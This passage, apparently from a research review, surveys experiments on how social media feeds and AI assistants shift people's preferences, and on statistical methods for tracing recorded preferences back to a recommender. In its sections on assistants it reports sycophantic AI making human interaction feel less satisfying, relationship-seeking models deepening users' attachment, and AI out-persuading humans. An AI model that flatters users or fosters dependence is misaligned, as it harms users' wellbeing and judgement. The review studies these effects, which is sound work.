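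Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test. They assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to keep their normal feeds or use one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, and one added news from credible sources. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations, roughly a move from the 50th percentile to the 51st. They also narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. Users given the alternatives spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X, and they reported slightly worse experiences. The final survey took place before the experiment ended, so the study did not measure whether the effects would last after a return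 to the normal feeds.

Warmth towards a party is an attitude. A change in warmth counts as a preference change under Franklin and colleagues' broad definition, but it is only indirect evidence of what people would choose. Someone can feel a little warmer towards the other party without changing her vote or the policies she supports.

### Whether switching the feed off undoes the change

In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered posts and added others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch from the feed they already used, so the researchers could test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

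Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their views in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. The shift appears to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Party allegiance and hostility between parties did not change significantly.

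Switching the algorithm off did not move views back. Reversing a shift of the same size would have lowered the index by about 0.12, but the index rose by about 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. A small sample does not explain this result, since this part of the experiment had about 3,800 participants and the part where an effect appeared had about 1,200.

The accounts that people follow partly explain this. Those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds available to them was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological. Someone who follows a new account because of the algorithm will keep seeing its posts after switching the algorithm off, so, as in the platform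 campaign, removing the original cause does not end the exposure. A chronological feed is therefore a poor baseline for anyone whose list of accounts the algorithm has already influenced.

However, nobody in the experiment spent seven weeks on the algorithm and then returned to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues instead infer that the shift would last because newcomers' views shifted when they started using the algorithm, while established users' views did not shift back when they stopped. The two groups may differ in other ways, because the algorithmic feed was the default and the newcomers had previously chosen the chronological one. The difference in how the groups responded remained when the researchers reweighted them to match on characteristics such as age and education, but they acknowledge that it could still reflect traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control.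 The experiment therefore shows that seven weeks without the algorithm did not noticeably change its established users' views. It is weaker evidence that a particular shift caused by the algorithm would last after the person stopped using it.

The ranking of policy areas in the X experiment comes closer to a preference than any other outcome in the feed experiments. But a person who has read more about crime may rank it higher only because she now believes there is more of it.

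| Experiment | Baseline | Exposure | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed ratings | A different displayed rating | One sitting | Stated liking |
| Bots on YouTube | Paths of real users | No people exposed | Videos offered and watched |
| YouTube-like site | Less slanted recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Political attitudes, viewing |
| Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram | Default algorithm | 3 months | Political attitudes, behaviour |
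| Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | Ordinary feed | 3 months | Political attitudes, behaviour |
| Hostile posts moved or added on X | Ordinary algorithmic feed | 7 days | Feelings towards the other party, emotions, behaviour |
| Five alternative rankings on three platforms | Default ranking | Up to 6 months | Partisan hostility, user experience, time spent |
| X's algorithm switched on or off | The setting people already used | 7 weeks | Policy priorities, attitudes, accounts followed |

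None of these results comes from people whom researchers had returned to a common feed for several weeks before asking again.

### What null results leave open

The null results rule out large, fast effects of the particular changes tested, but they are much weaker evidence against slow effects. Suppose a feed moves some taste by 0.02 standard deviations every three months. A three-month experiment could easily miss this, but at the same rate the shift would reach 0.4 standard deviations after five years. Real shifts may level off or fade. Stray and colleagues suspect that their experiment captured the full effect, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. That experience may not carry over to deeper tastes and loyalties. In its summary of the X study, the University of St.Gallen, where one of the study's researchers works, suggests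 that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

Most participants had also used the platforms for years before the experiments began. If a feed shifts users' preferences mostly in their first months, removing it later may change nothing, and both groups will keep that shift. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture the effects of earlier use, and they call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users. They tested whether effects differed by when people had joined Facebook and found no difference. They also warn that reducing exposure to like-minded content may have a smaller effect than increasing it would, but they chose to reduce it for ethical reasons.

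A comparison of treatment and control groups can entirely miss an effect on the whole population. If recommenders lead politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, people in both groups read them. Both groups also talk to friends and relatives who use the ordinary feed. If public opinion moves by 5 points and both groups move with it, the difference between them is zero.

Small effects can also matter because platforms are so large. Nyhan and colleagues designed their study to detect a difference of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters. They would probably have missed a shift of 1 point, yet 1% of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users at the time was 2.3 million people.

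None of this is evidence that slow or population-wide effects exist. A critic who explains away every null result by appealing to such effects makes the claim untestable. Researchers should instead run experiments that could detect them.

### What a platform would have to run

A platform could measure its own effect on preferences by withholding personalisation from a random group of new users for many months and comparing them with new users who get the normal feed. This would begin at the first login, so that the recommender has not already shaped the control group's tastes. The platform would also have to withhold personalised suggestions of accounts to follow, because the algorithm would otherwise influence the group's feeds through them.

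The feed shown to the held-out group determines what the experiment measures. Comparison with a random feed shows the overall effect of the recommender's choices, but many people in the held-out group might leave. A feed of the most popular items would keep more of them, though it could shift their tastes towards what is already popular. The company could try both feeds on separate groups to see whether the measured effect depends on the baseline.

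Every few months, the company would ask all the groups to choose from the same list of options, and it would keep the answers out of the recommender's training data. It would ask about beliefs separately. It would also have to survey people who had stopped using the platform, because people who dislike an impersonal feed may leave sooner, and those who remain would then not be comparable with the other group.

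At the end, the company would move half of each group to the other feed. People who go from personalised to impersonal recommendations would provide the test missing from the experiment on X, because the company would have measured the shift in the same people before removing its cause. It would then have to track them for months and reset the followed accounts and viewing histories of some of them. Comparing those people with the rest would show how much of a lasting shift depends on the follows and clicks they accumulated under the old feed.

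Large platforms have enough users to detect small shifts in preference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.03 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs about 17,400 people in each group. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For each group, the researchers made one category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent by replacing randomly chosen recommendations from outside that category. They measured behaviour to estimate how recommendations affect what people watch. A randomised experiment of that size could also test whether tastes change, if the company later offered every group the same choices. A more serious obstacle is commercial, because people who don't get personalised recommendations are likely to use the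 service less, as they did when Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm.

Holding out individuals would still miss effects that pass through other people. A company could measure these effects by introducing personalisation in some towns or countries before others, in random order, and comparing whole populations. The estimates would be less precise because the company would have far fewer units to compare. Posts also cross borders easily, so personalisation in one place could still affect people in another.

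Even an ideal experiment of this kind measures only a difference between groups. If 30% of people with the personalised feed choose the diving film and 20% of the held-out group do, the feed has changed the choice of at least 10 people in every 100. The company still would not know which of the 30 would have chosen something else without the feed.

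## Measuring preference shifts caused by AI assistants

Researchers can run experiments on assistants without a platform's help. They instruct a model to behave in a chosen way, randomly decide who talks to it, and ask everyone the same questions before and after. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026. Interpreting their results requires knowing how much people's answers change without an assistant.

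### Answers that change on their own

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 such choices. Eight facts described each patient, including years of life to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people would not recognise them. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice about 6 to 20% of the time. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour.

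Some of these changes were probably noise, but others may have been real changes of mind. The half of participants with the steadiest answers came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They could have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell the two apart from a record of choices and would have to ask people for their reasons.

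If a company asks its users a hard question before and after two weeks with an assistant, one in ten might answer differently the second time even if the assistant had no effect. In a large group, such random changes roughly cancel out. For example, if 25 of 100 people choose an option, and five of them later drop it while five others take it up, the share is still 25% although ten people have changed their answers. A difference between two large groups can therefore be good evidence of a shift, even though one person's changed answer is weak evidence.

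General statements about what people want seem steadier. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had written a few sentences in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 92.0% agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences, although 46.8% chose to edit it. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

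This is some evidence against a large effect of AI use on such preferences, but people easily agree with their own words. They can also keep endorsing a broad statement while their more specific preferences change. For example, someone can want AI to be "helpful and honest" for years while coming to prefer much longer answers. Only one theme, a wish for personalised guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. Using AI may have encouraged that wish, but so may two years of advertising for personalised products, and the study had no comparison group that did not use AI.

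### Choosing whom to confide in

The most direct evidence that assistants shift preferences is about people's preferences for assistants themselves. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned the listener at random, so many people got the one they had not chosen. Each pair texted for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the researchers told both AI and human listeners to be supportive.

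The two experiments together had 944 participants after exclusions. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to an AI made people more likely to choose one later, whichever listener they had originally wanted.

Most of the movement was away from AI. Shi and colleagues' counts imply that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen an AI at the start. The share therefore rose by about 2 percentage points after people talked to an AI and fell by about 17 after they talked to a person. These changes are hard to interpret because the human option was "another participant" in the first question and "a human stranger" in the second, and because there was no group without a conversation. The experiments do show that the two kinds of conversation had different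 effects. Talking to an AI shifted people towards AI by a lot relative to talking to a person, but hardly at all relative to their initial choices.

People also learned something about the listeners. After talking to an AI, they rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. People who had wanted a human and got one rated the support 0.69 points lower than they had expected. The human listeners were other participants, who wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote about 57. A friend or a therapist might have done better. Some people may therefore have changed their choices because their beliefs about AI had changed, even though they still wanted the same things from a listener.

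### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

Both experiments asked about future choices right after a single chat. With OpenAI, Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to vent to or talk to about personal issues. They could pick both a chatbot and a human, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

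| Daily conversations | Chose AI, first day | Chose AI, last day | Chose a human, first day | Chose a human, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Across all participants, both changes were small, at 0.12 standard deviations. They were concentrated in the personal and open-ended groups. After adjustment for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. The odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. The open-ended group also moved away from humans, but its decline did not differ significantly from the non-personal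 group's.

The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day, so familiarity with it cannot fully explain the shift. What people talked about made a difference. Even a little personal conversation may be enough, because the share choosing AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group as in the personal group. An automated classifier labelled only 9.6% of the open-ended group's conversations as emotional support, or roughly three in a month, compared with 43.1% of the personal group's. Other kinds of personal conversation may also have contributed.

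Shi and colleagues also found that people were more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings, expressed affection or shown empathy, or if they had often shared problems. These are correlations within the experiment, so the sympathy need not have caused the preference. A person who is warming to ChatGPT will probably confide in it more and get more sympathy in return.

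The study has weaknesses that could affect its estimate of the effect's size. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, fewer than 40% remained in the analysis. The groups also differed on the first day, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI. If the groups were of similar size, random assignment would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time. The gap may have arisen because people who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot left the personal group. Adjusting for initial preferences reduces this problem, but the people who left might also have reacted differently to the conversations. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, list dropout as a common weakness of long trials with chatbots and add that people may talk differently when they know researchers are recording them.

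The study had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT, and its last survey came on day 28, just after the daily conversations ended. The survey recorded whom people said they would choose, which may differ from whom they actually turned to.

### Value priorities that shift for one task

A preference can also shift while someone is using an assistant and then shift back. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, including whether to move to another city for a better-paid job when one's partner likes the current city. After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers averaged the ratings for personal values, such as achievement and independence, and subtracted the average for social values, such as security and concern for others.

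For the second dilemma, three groups of 50 people talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used an AI for the first or third dilemma.

Relative to the readers, people who had talked to a model moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the median to between the 64th and 70th percentiles. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for values such as achievement. By the third dilemma, the differences from the readers had shrunk to between -0.06 and 0.08 points, and none were statistically significant. Groups of 50 are too small to rule out a slight remaining shift.

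The three models shifted people's preferences in much the same direction, so the effect was not limited to one company's product. But it may have come from the extra time people spent thinking rather than from anything the models wrote. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, and thinking longer about a dilemma might itself bring career and ambition to mind. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time and reflection.

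They interpret the result as a change in which values were active during the judgement, with the person's broader priorities probably unchanged. If so, the shift could still affect the advice someone gives or the job she accepts. A developer who asked users about their values at the end of a chat would also record their temporary priorities as their usual ones.

### Opinions after writing help and conversation

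Researchers have more follow-up data on opinions than on values. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to favour one side. The assistant changed what they wrote and shifted the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. In later work on biased writing assistants, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, most people did not notice the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. An interactive assistant also shifted attitudes more than the same suggestions presented as fixed text.

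One possible mechanism is that people adapt the assistant's text until it feels like their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI suggestions, describes writers putting a suggested idea into their own tone and connecting it with their own experiences. Because its evidence is not strictly causal, the study presents this as a possibility for experiments to test.

Conversation can cause large shifts in opinion that mostly fade within months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed an issue with an AI or a skilled human persuader. Immediately afterwards, the AI had shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points and the humans by 7.3. The researchers re-contacted 2,782 participants 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders'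 effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, on charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

About a seventh of the AI's effect on attitudes therefore survived. That effect came from a single conversation, and none of the participants were talking to the AI about the issue every day. A smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found that changes in moral judgements persisted after about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up. The two results are compatible, since an effect can last two weeks and still mostly disappear within a year. As in the feed experiments, these measures cannot distinguish a change in what people want from a change in what they believe.

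### Falling diversity after model updates

Small effects could still add up if developers train each new model on data from people whom the last one influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real use.

In the mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person combines her own observations with the AI's answer, and the AI bases its answer on what all the people believe. Everyone treats the AI as an independent source, although part of its answer comes from their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, the AI learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$ and each person gives the AI's answer a weight of $\lambda_2$, the group fails to reach the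 truth whenever

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each source less weight as the group grows, which would make the condition harder to meet. The model is about beliefs, for which there is a right answer. Showing that a group had converged on the wrong preferences would require some other standard.

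In the simulation, 100 copies of a small language model played people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority on four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority could see what all of them believed. On every topic, the group converged on a view near one end of the range. Language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do, so the result illustrates how convergence could happen but is little evidence of how likely it is.

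To study real use, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over a year. They used a language model to extract concepts from the users' messages and arranged these in a tree, from general categories down to specific ideas. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. Their measure of diversity is higher when two concepts picked at random tend to share only a broad category rather than a specific one.

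Over the year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results were clearer around the dates when the site switched to a new version of either model. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden change in the slope of the trend on one of those dates suggests that the update contributed to it. On the main measure, the slope decreased at all three updates for which data were available, although other measures gave mixed results for the last update.

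The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the drop came only from different people arriving. All six measures of diversity fell for these users after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure was not significant (p = 0.07).

This design cannot show that ChatGPT narrowed anyone's preferences. Everyone on the site got the new version at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and anything else that happened around those dates could have contributed. The new version also differed from the old one in many ways besides being trained on recent user data. If it answered some kinds of question better, people might have asked more of those, making their messages less varied without any change in their preferences. And a message shows what someone wanted help with that day, so a user who spends a month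 asking about one religious festival has not necessarily lost interest in other religions. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage, say they do not know why the drops occurred, and suggest that AI companies randomise which users get which version.

### Whether people simply like a good product

The evidence only partly fits an innocent explanation for the shift towards confiding in AI, which is that people tried a product, found that it worked well, and wanted to use it again. In Shi and colleagues' short experiments, which fit this explanation, people came to think better of the AI's support and then chose it more often. But people who had wanted a human and got an AI also became more likely to choose an AI, even though they did not report significantly more empathy or enjoyment than people who had talked to a human, only more satisfaction.

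*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants that differed only in how they responded to people's views. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Most people still preferred friends and family to AI for advice, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) among people with the sycophantic AI than among those with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, though they spent no less time with other people.

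The two groups had equally capable assistants, so better advice probably doesn't explain the difference. People with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful, and feeling understood statistically accounted for a large part of the shift. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of people who tried all three styles wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they found it easy to talk to and felt understood. Whether such preferences reflect a good product depends on what people want from it. A flattering assistant may work well for company, but users' satisfaction is poor evidence that they are getting sound advice.

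A longer experiment measured separately how much people enjoyed an assistant and how much they wanted more of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activations of a language model to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warmer versions were never significantly more helpful. Yet people's sadness at ending the conversations rose over the month, and faster with the warmer versions. The warmer versions also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future. A month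 of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

People's wish for more of the product did not follow their enjoyment of it, which is the best evidence that they weren't only discovering a good product. The evidence isn't decisive, because people still found the warmer versions more engaging on average, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings developers typically use in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour later. The PRISM-X experiment shows how that could affect the next model. Training on people's ratings made a model more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship, and people gave higher ratings to responses with more of both traits.

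The experiments also differ in how long they followed people:

| What shifted | Size when first measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of listener after one chat (Shi and colleagues) | 24.6 points between the AI and human groups | Straight after the chat |
| Choosing AI for personal issues (Shi and colleagues) | Up 11.6 points with personal topics | Day 28, as the daily chats ended |
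| Preferring friends and family to AI for advice (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Gap 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale | Three weeks, as the chats ended |
| Personal over social values (Rahman and colleagues) | 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale | Gone by the next task |
| Attitudes after persuasion by AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

Of these shifts, the one towards confiding in AI looks most like a change in preference, but nobody has measured whether it lasts after people stop using the assistant. Satisfaction with a good product could also explain this shift most easily, at least in part. Satisfaction explains the shift in value priorities less well, since people's ratings of the assistant did not significantly predict how far their values moved. It has little to do with the shift in policy attitudes, where people had no product to enjoy and most of the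 effect was gone within a year.

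## Tracing recorded preferences back to the system

The experiments on feeds and assistants compare groups of people, but a developer who wants to retrain a recommender on last year's ratings usually has data collected without a control group. To discount the ratings that the system caused, the developer first has to identify them. How they can do this depends on whether the company kept only the ratings, or also kept a log of what the system recommended or the results of a randomised experiment.

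### Working from the ratings alone

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, used the least information, a single table of users' ratings with no dates and no record of what the recommender had shown. They treat the table as a sum:

$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}} + R_{\text{recom}}$$

$R_{\text{obs}}$ holds the recorded ratings, $R_{\text{recom}}$ is the recommender's contribution to them, and $R_{\text{true}}$ is the rest. The word "true" is misleading, because $R_{\text{true}}$ includes the effects of advertising, friends and any other outside influence. The baseline is a world that lacks only the recommender, so if a viewer likes cave-diving films because of an advertising campaign, her rating counts as true.

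Any single rating could belong to either part, so nobody can split the table without assumptions. Sinha and colleagues make five:

1. The recommender predicts a user's rating of an item from her ratings of similar items. Its contribution enters the table where she follows the recommendation and agrees with it.
2. A probability can stand in for the record of who followed which recommendation, which researchers could obtain only by interviewing users.
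3. The recommender leaves each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged.
4. A single constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the feedback, and its effect weakens by a further factor of $\alpha$ with each round.
5. The feedback is weak enough for its effects to add up to a finite total.

The method then applies a singular value decomposition, a standard technique that breaks a table into separate patterns. One pattern might be that people who like one war film tend to like the others. Each pattern has a singular value, $\sigma$, which measures its strength. Under the five assumptions, the recommender strengthens the patterns but does not otherwise alter them:

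$$\sigma_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{1-\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}$$

Solving this for the true value gives the formula that removes the feedback:

$$\sigma_{\text{true}} = -\frac{1}{2\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{obs}}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4\alpha^2\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2} + \frac{1}{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an observed value of 2 becomes $-0.5 + \sqrt{2.25} = 1$, and an observed value of 0.5 becomes $-2 + \sqrt{6}$, or about 0.45. The correction removes half of the strong pattern's strength but only a tenth of the weak one's, because a recommender that relies on similarity amplifies strong patterns proportionally more. Starting from a true value of 1, successive rounds of feedback add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, bringing the total to 2. Starting from 0.45, the first round adds only about 0.045.

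The formula can therefore go wrong in two ways. Parents of small children would probably show a strong pattern of liking cartoons even without a recommender, and the formula would shrink that pattern too. But if a feed gives a few hundred people a taste for cave diving, the pattern may be so weak that the formula barely changes it.

### What the deconvolution scores detect

Sinha and colleagues compare each item's recorded ratings with the recalculated ones to find individual ratings that the recommender influenced. Without feedback, plotting one set against the other should give points close to a straight line. The method flags ratings that are too far from the line, and the share of ratings flagged is the dataset's overall score.

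| Ratings | Source of feedback | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes (two datasets) | None | 4.9% and 3.9% |
| MusicLab songs, no download counts | None | 10.7% |
| MusicLab songs, with download counts | Other listeners' choices | 15.1% |
| MovieLens films (three datasets, smallest first) | Recommender | 28.3%, 30.3% and 38.2% |
| Netflix films and shows | Recommender | 26.6% |

The order is encouraging, since the MovieLens and Netflix datasets all score higher than the joke and music datasets. But the method also flagged 4 to 11% of ratings where there was no feedback. MusicLab was an experimental music market without a recommender of this kind, and showing listeners how often others had downloaded each song raised the score by more than 4 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works, because download counts create a similar kind of feedback.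 But it also means the method can attribute other people's influence to a recommender, even though $R_{\text{true}}$ is defined to include that influence.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the Netflix score is lower than the MovieLens scores because Netflix's recommendations matched users' true tastes better. Another possible explanation is that Netflix's recommender had less influence. For the real datasets, they set $\alpha$ to 1, the value that separates recommended from other ratings most sharply, rather than estimating it from the data. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for estimating how many ratings a recommender caused.

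Sinha and colleagues could check individual ratings only in simulations, where they knew which ones came from recommendations. The method identified those ratings well, though the simulated recommender worked much as the method assumes. For Netflix they had only indirect checks. For example, a recommender is more likely to introduce people to the first season of a show than to the second, and the method gave the first season the higher score for 31 of 40 shows.

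Even a correct flag would not show that anyone's taste had changed, because a recommender can lead someone to record a preference that it did not cause. A woman may rate a film only because the recommender showed it to her, but she might have loved it just as much if a friend had lent it to her.

### Correcting for what the system chose to show

A company that logs its recommendations can correct its preference data for the effect of those recommendations. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of two users who both like drama, but one also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the recommender shows both of them drama first, both rate it highly, so it shows them more drama and wrongly treats them as having the same tastes. The recommender has collected a skewed sample of the users' preferences without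 changing them.

Their correction gives each rating a weight equal to one divided by the probability that the system would recommend that item to that user, given its estimates at the time. Suppose 100 people would rate a diving film 5 and another 100 would rate it 3. The system shows it to 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, so the average recorded rating is 4.8. Each rating from the first group gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each from the second a weight of 1/0.1. Each group then counts as 100 people, and the weighted average is 4, the correct average for all 200.

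The calculation fails for any item that the system would never show to a given user, since the weight would be infinite. This happens often, because many recommenders do not show people the same item twice. In these cases, Krauth and colleagues use information from other times when the system could have recommended the item. They have to assume that the user would have given the same rating at any of those times, and that recommending one item does not affect ratings of other items.

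In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings by about 9%, from 2.001 to 1.818. An earlier correction reduced it to 1.896. All the tests used simulated users.

In the causal model behind the method, a user's true preferences affect her ratings at every step, and nothing affects the preferences. The correction therefore suits selective exposure but not preference shifts. Suppose a viewer would have rated a diving film 2 in January but rates it 5 in June, after months of diving clips. The correction may change how much the 5 counts in training, but it still treats the 5 as evidence of what she has always liked. Krauth and colleagues say that developers could extend the method to preferences that vary over time. The extended model would allow her taste to change between January and June, but it still wouldn't include the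 clips as a cause of the change.

### Newer methods and the same gap

Later work has mostly improved the correction for selective exposure. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2025 review, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a correction over repeated rounds of retraining. The review focused on loops in the model's data and excluded those in which users' preferences change, so its count doesn't show how many methods address preference change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes modeling how recommendations change preferences either by adapting existing models from psychology and the study of opinion or by learning the pattern of change from data. Researchers have used such models mainly to forecast how a new recommender would shift preferences, rather than to identify which recorded preferences an earlier one shaped.

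The Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, comes closest to separating taste from the recommender's influence at scale. It models the appeal of a title to a user as the sum of her taste for it, a bonus if Netflix is recommending it, and chance. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US users. They could estimate the bonus because Netflix varies its recommendations partly at random in order to learn, so similar users see different titles. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the results of the company's randomised experiment.

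People to whom Netflix recommends a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user would be without the recommendation. According to the model, 51.3% of this gap exists because Netflix picks people who would have been more likely to watch anyway, and the recommendation causes the rest. The effect it would have on an average user makes up 6.8% of the gap, and its extra effect on the people Netflix picks makes up 41.9%.

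These figures describe what people watch, and the model calculates each user's current taste from everything she has watched so far. If last month's recommendations led her to watch ten diving films and she came to like them, the model counts that liking as her own taste this month. The bonus captures only the influence of the titles on her screen today. Removing it from the records would remove the system's immediate influence but leave its lasting influence, which is the part that most resembles a preference shift.

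### The limits of blaming one preference on the system

A randomised experiment can show that a system shifted preferences, but it cannot identify the people affected. Suppose 60% of people exposed to a system prefer option A, compared with 45% of a randomised control group. For an exposed person who prefers A, the chance that the system caused this preference is at least 25% and at most about 92%, and the experiment cannot narrow that range.

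The reason is that people can respond to exposure in four ways. Some would prefer A with or without it, some only with it, some only without it, and some in neither case. The experiment fixes two totals. The first two types must add up to 60% of people, and the first and third to 45%. Many combinations fit, including these three:

| Type of person (per 100) | Nobody turned away from A | 15 turned away | 40 turned away |
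|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A either way | 45 | 30 | 5 |
| Prefers A only if exposed | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| Prefers A only if not exposed | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Never prefers A | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Chance that an exposed supporter owes the preference to the system | 25% | 50% | 92% |

In each column, 60 of 100 exposed people and 45 of 100 unexposed people prefer A, so the experiment would give the same result in all three. A larger sample would estimate these two proportions more precisely but would not show which column is right, because no experiment can observe the same person both with and without the exposure.

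Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, derive the general rule. They define the probability of necessity, $PN$, as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a possible cause, given that both in fact happened. Write $p$ for the share of exposed people who prefer A and $q$ for the share of the control group who do. If chance decides who gets the exposure, then

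$$\frac{\max(0,\,p-q)}{p} \le PN \le \frac{\min(p,\,1-q)}{p}$$

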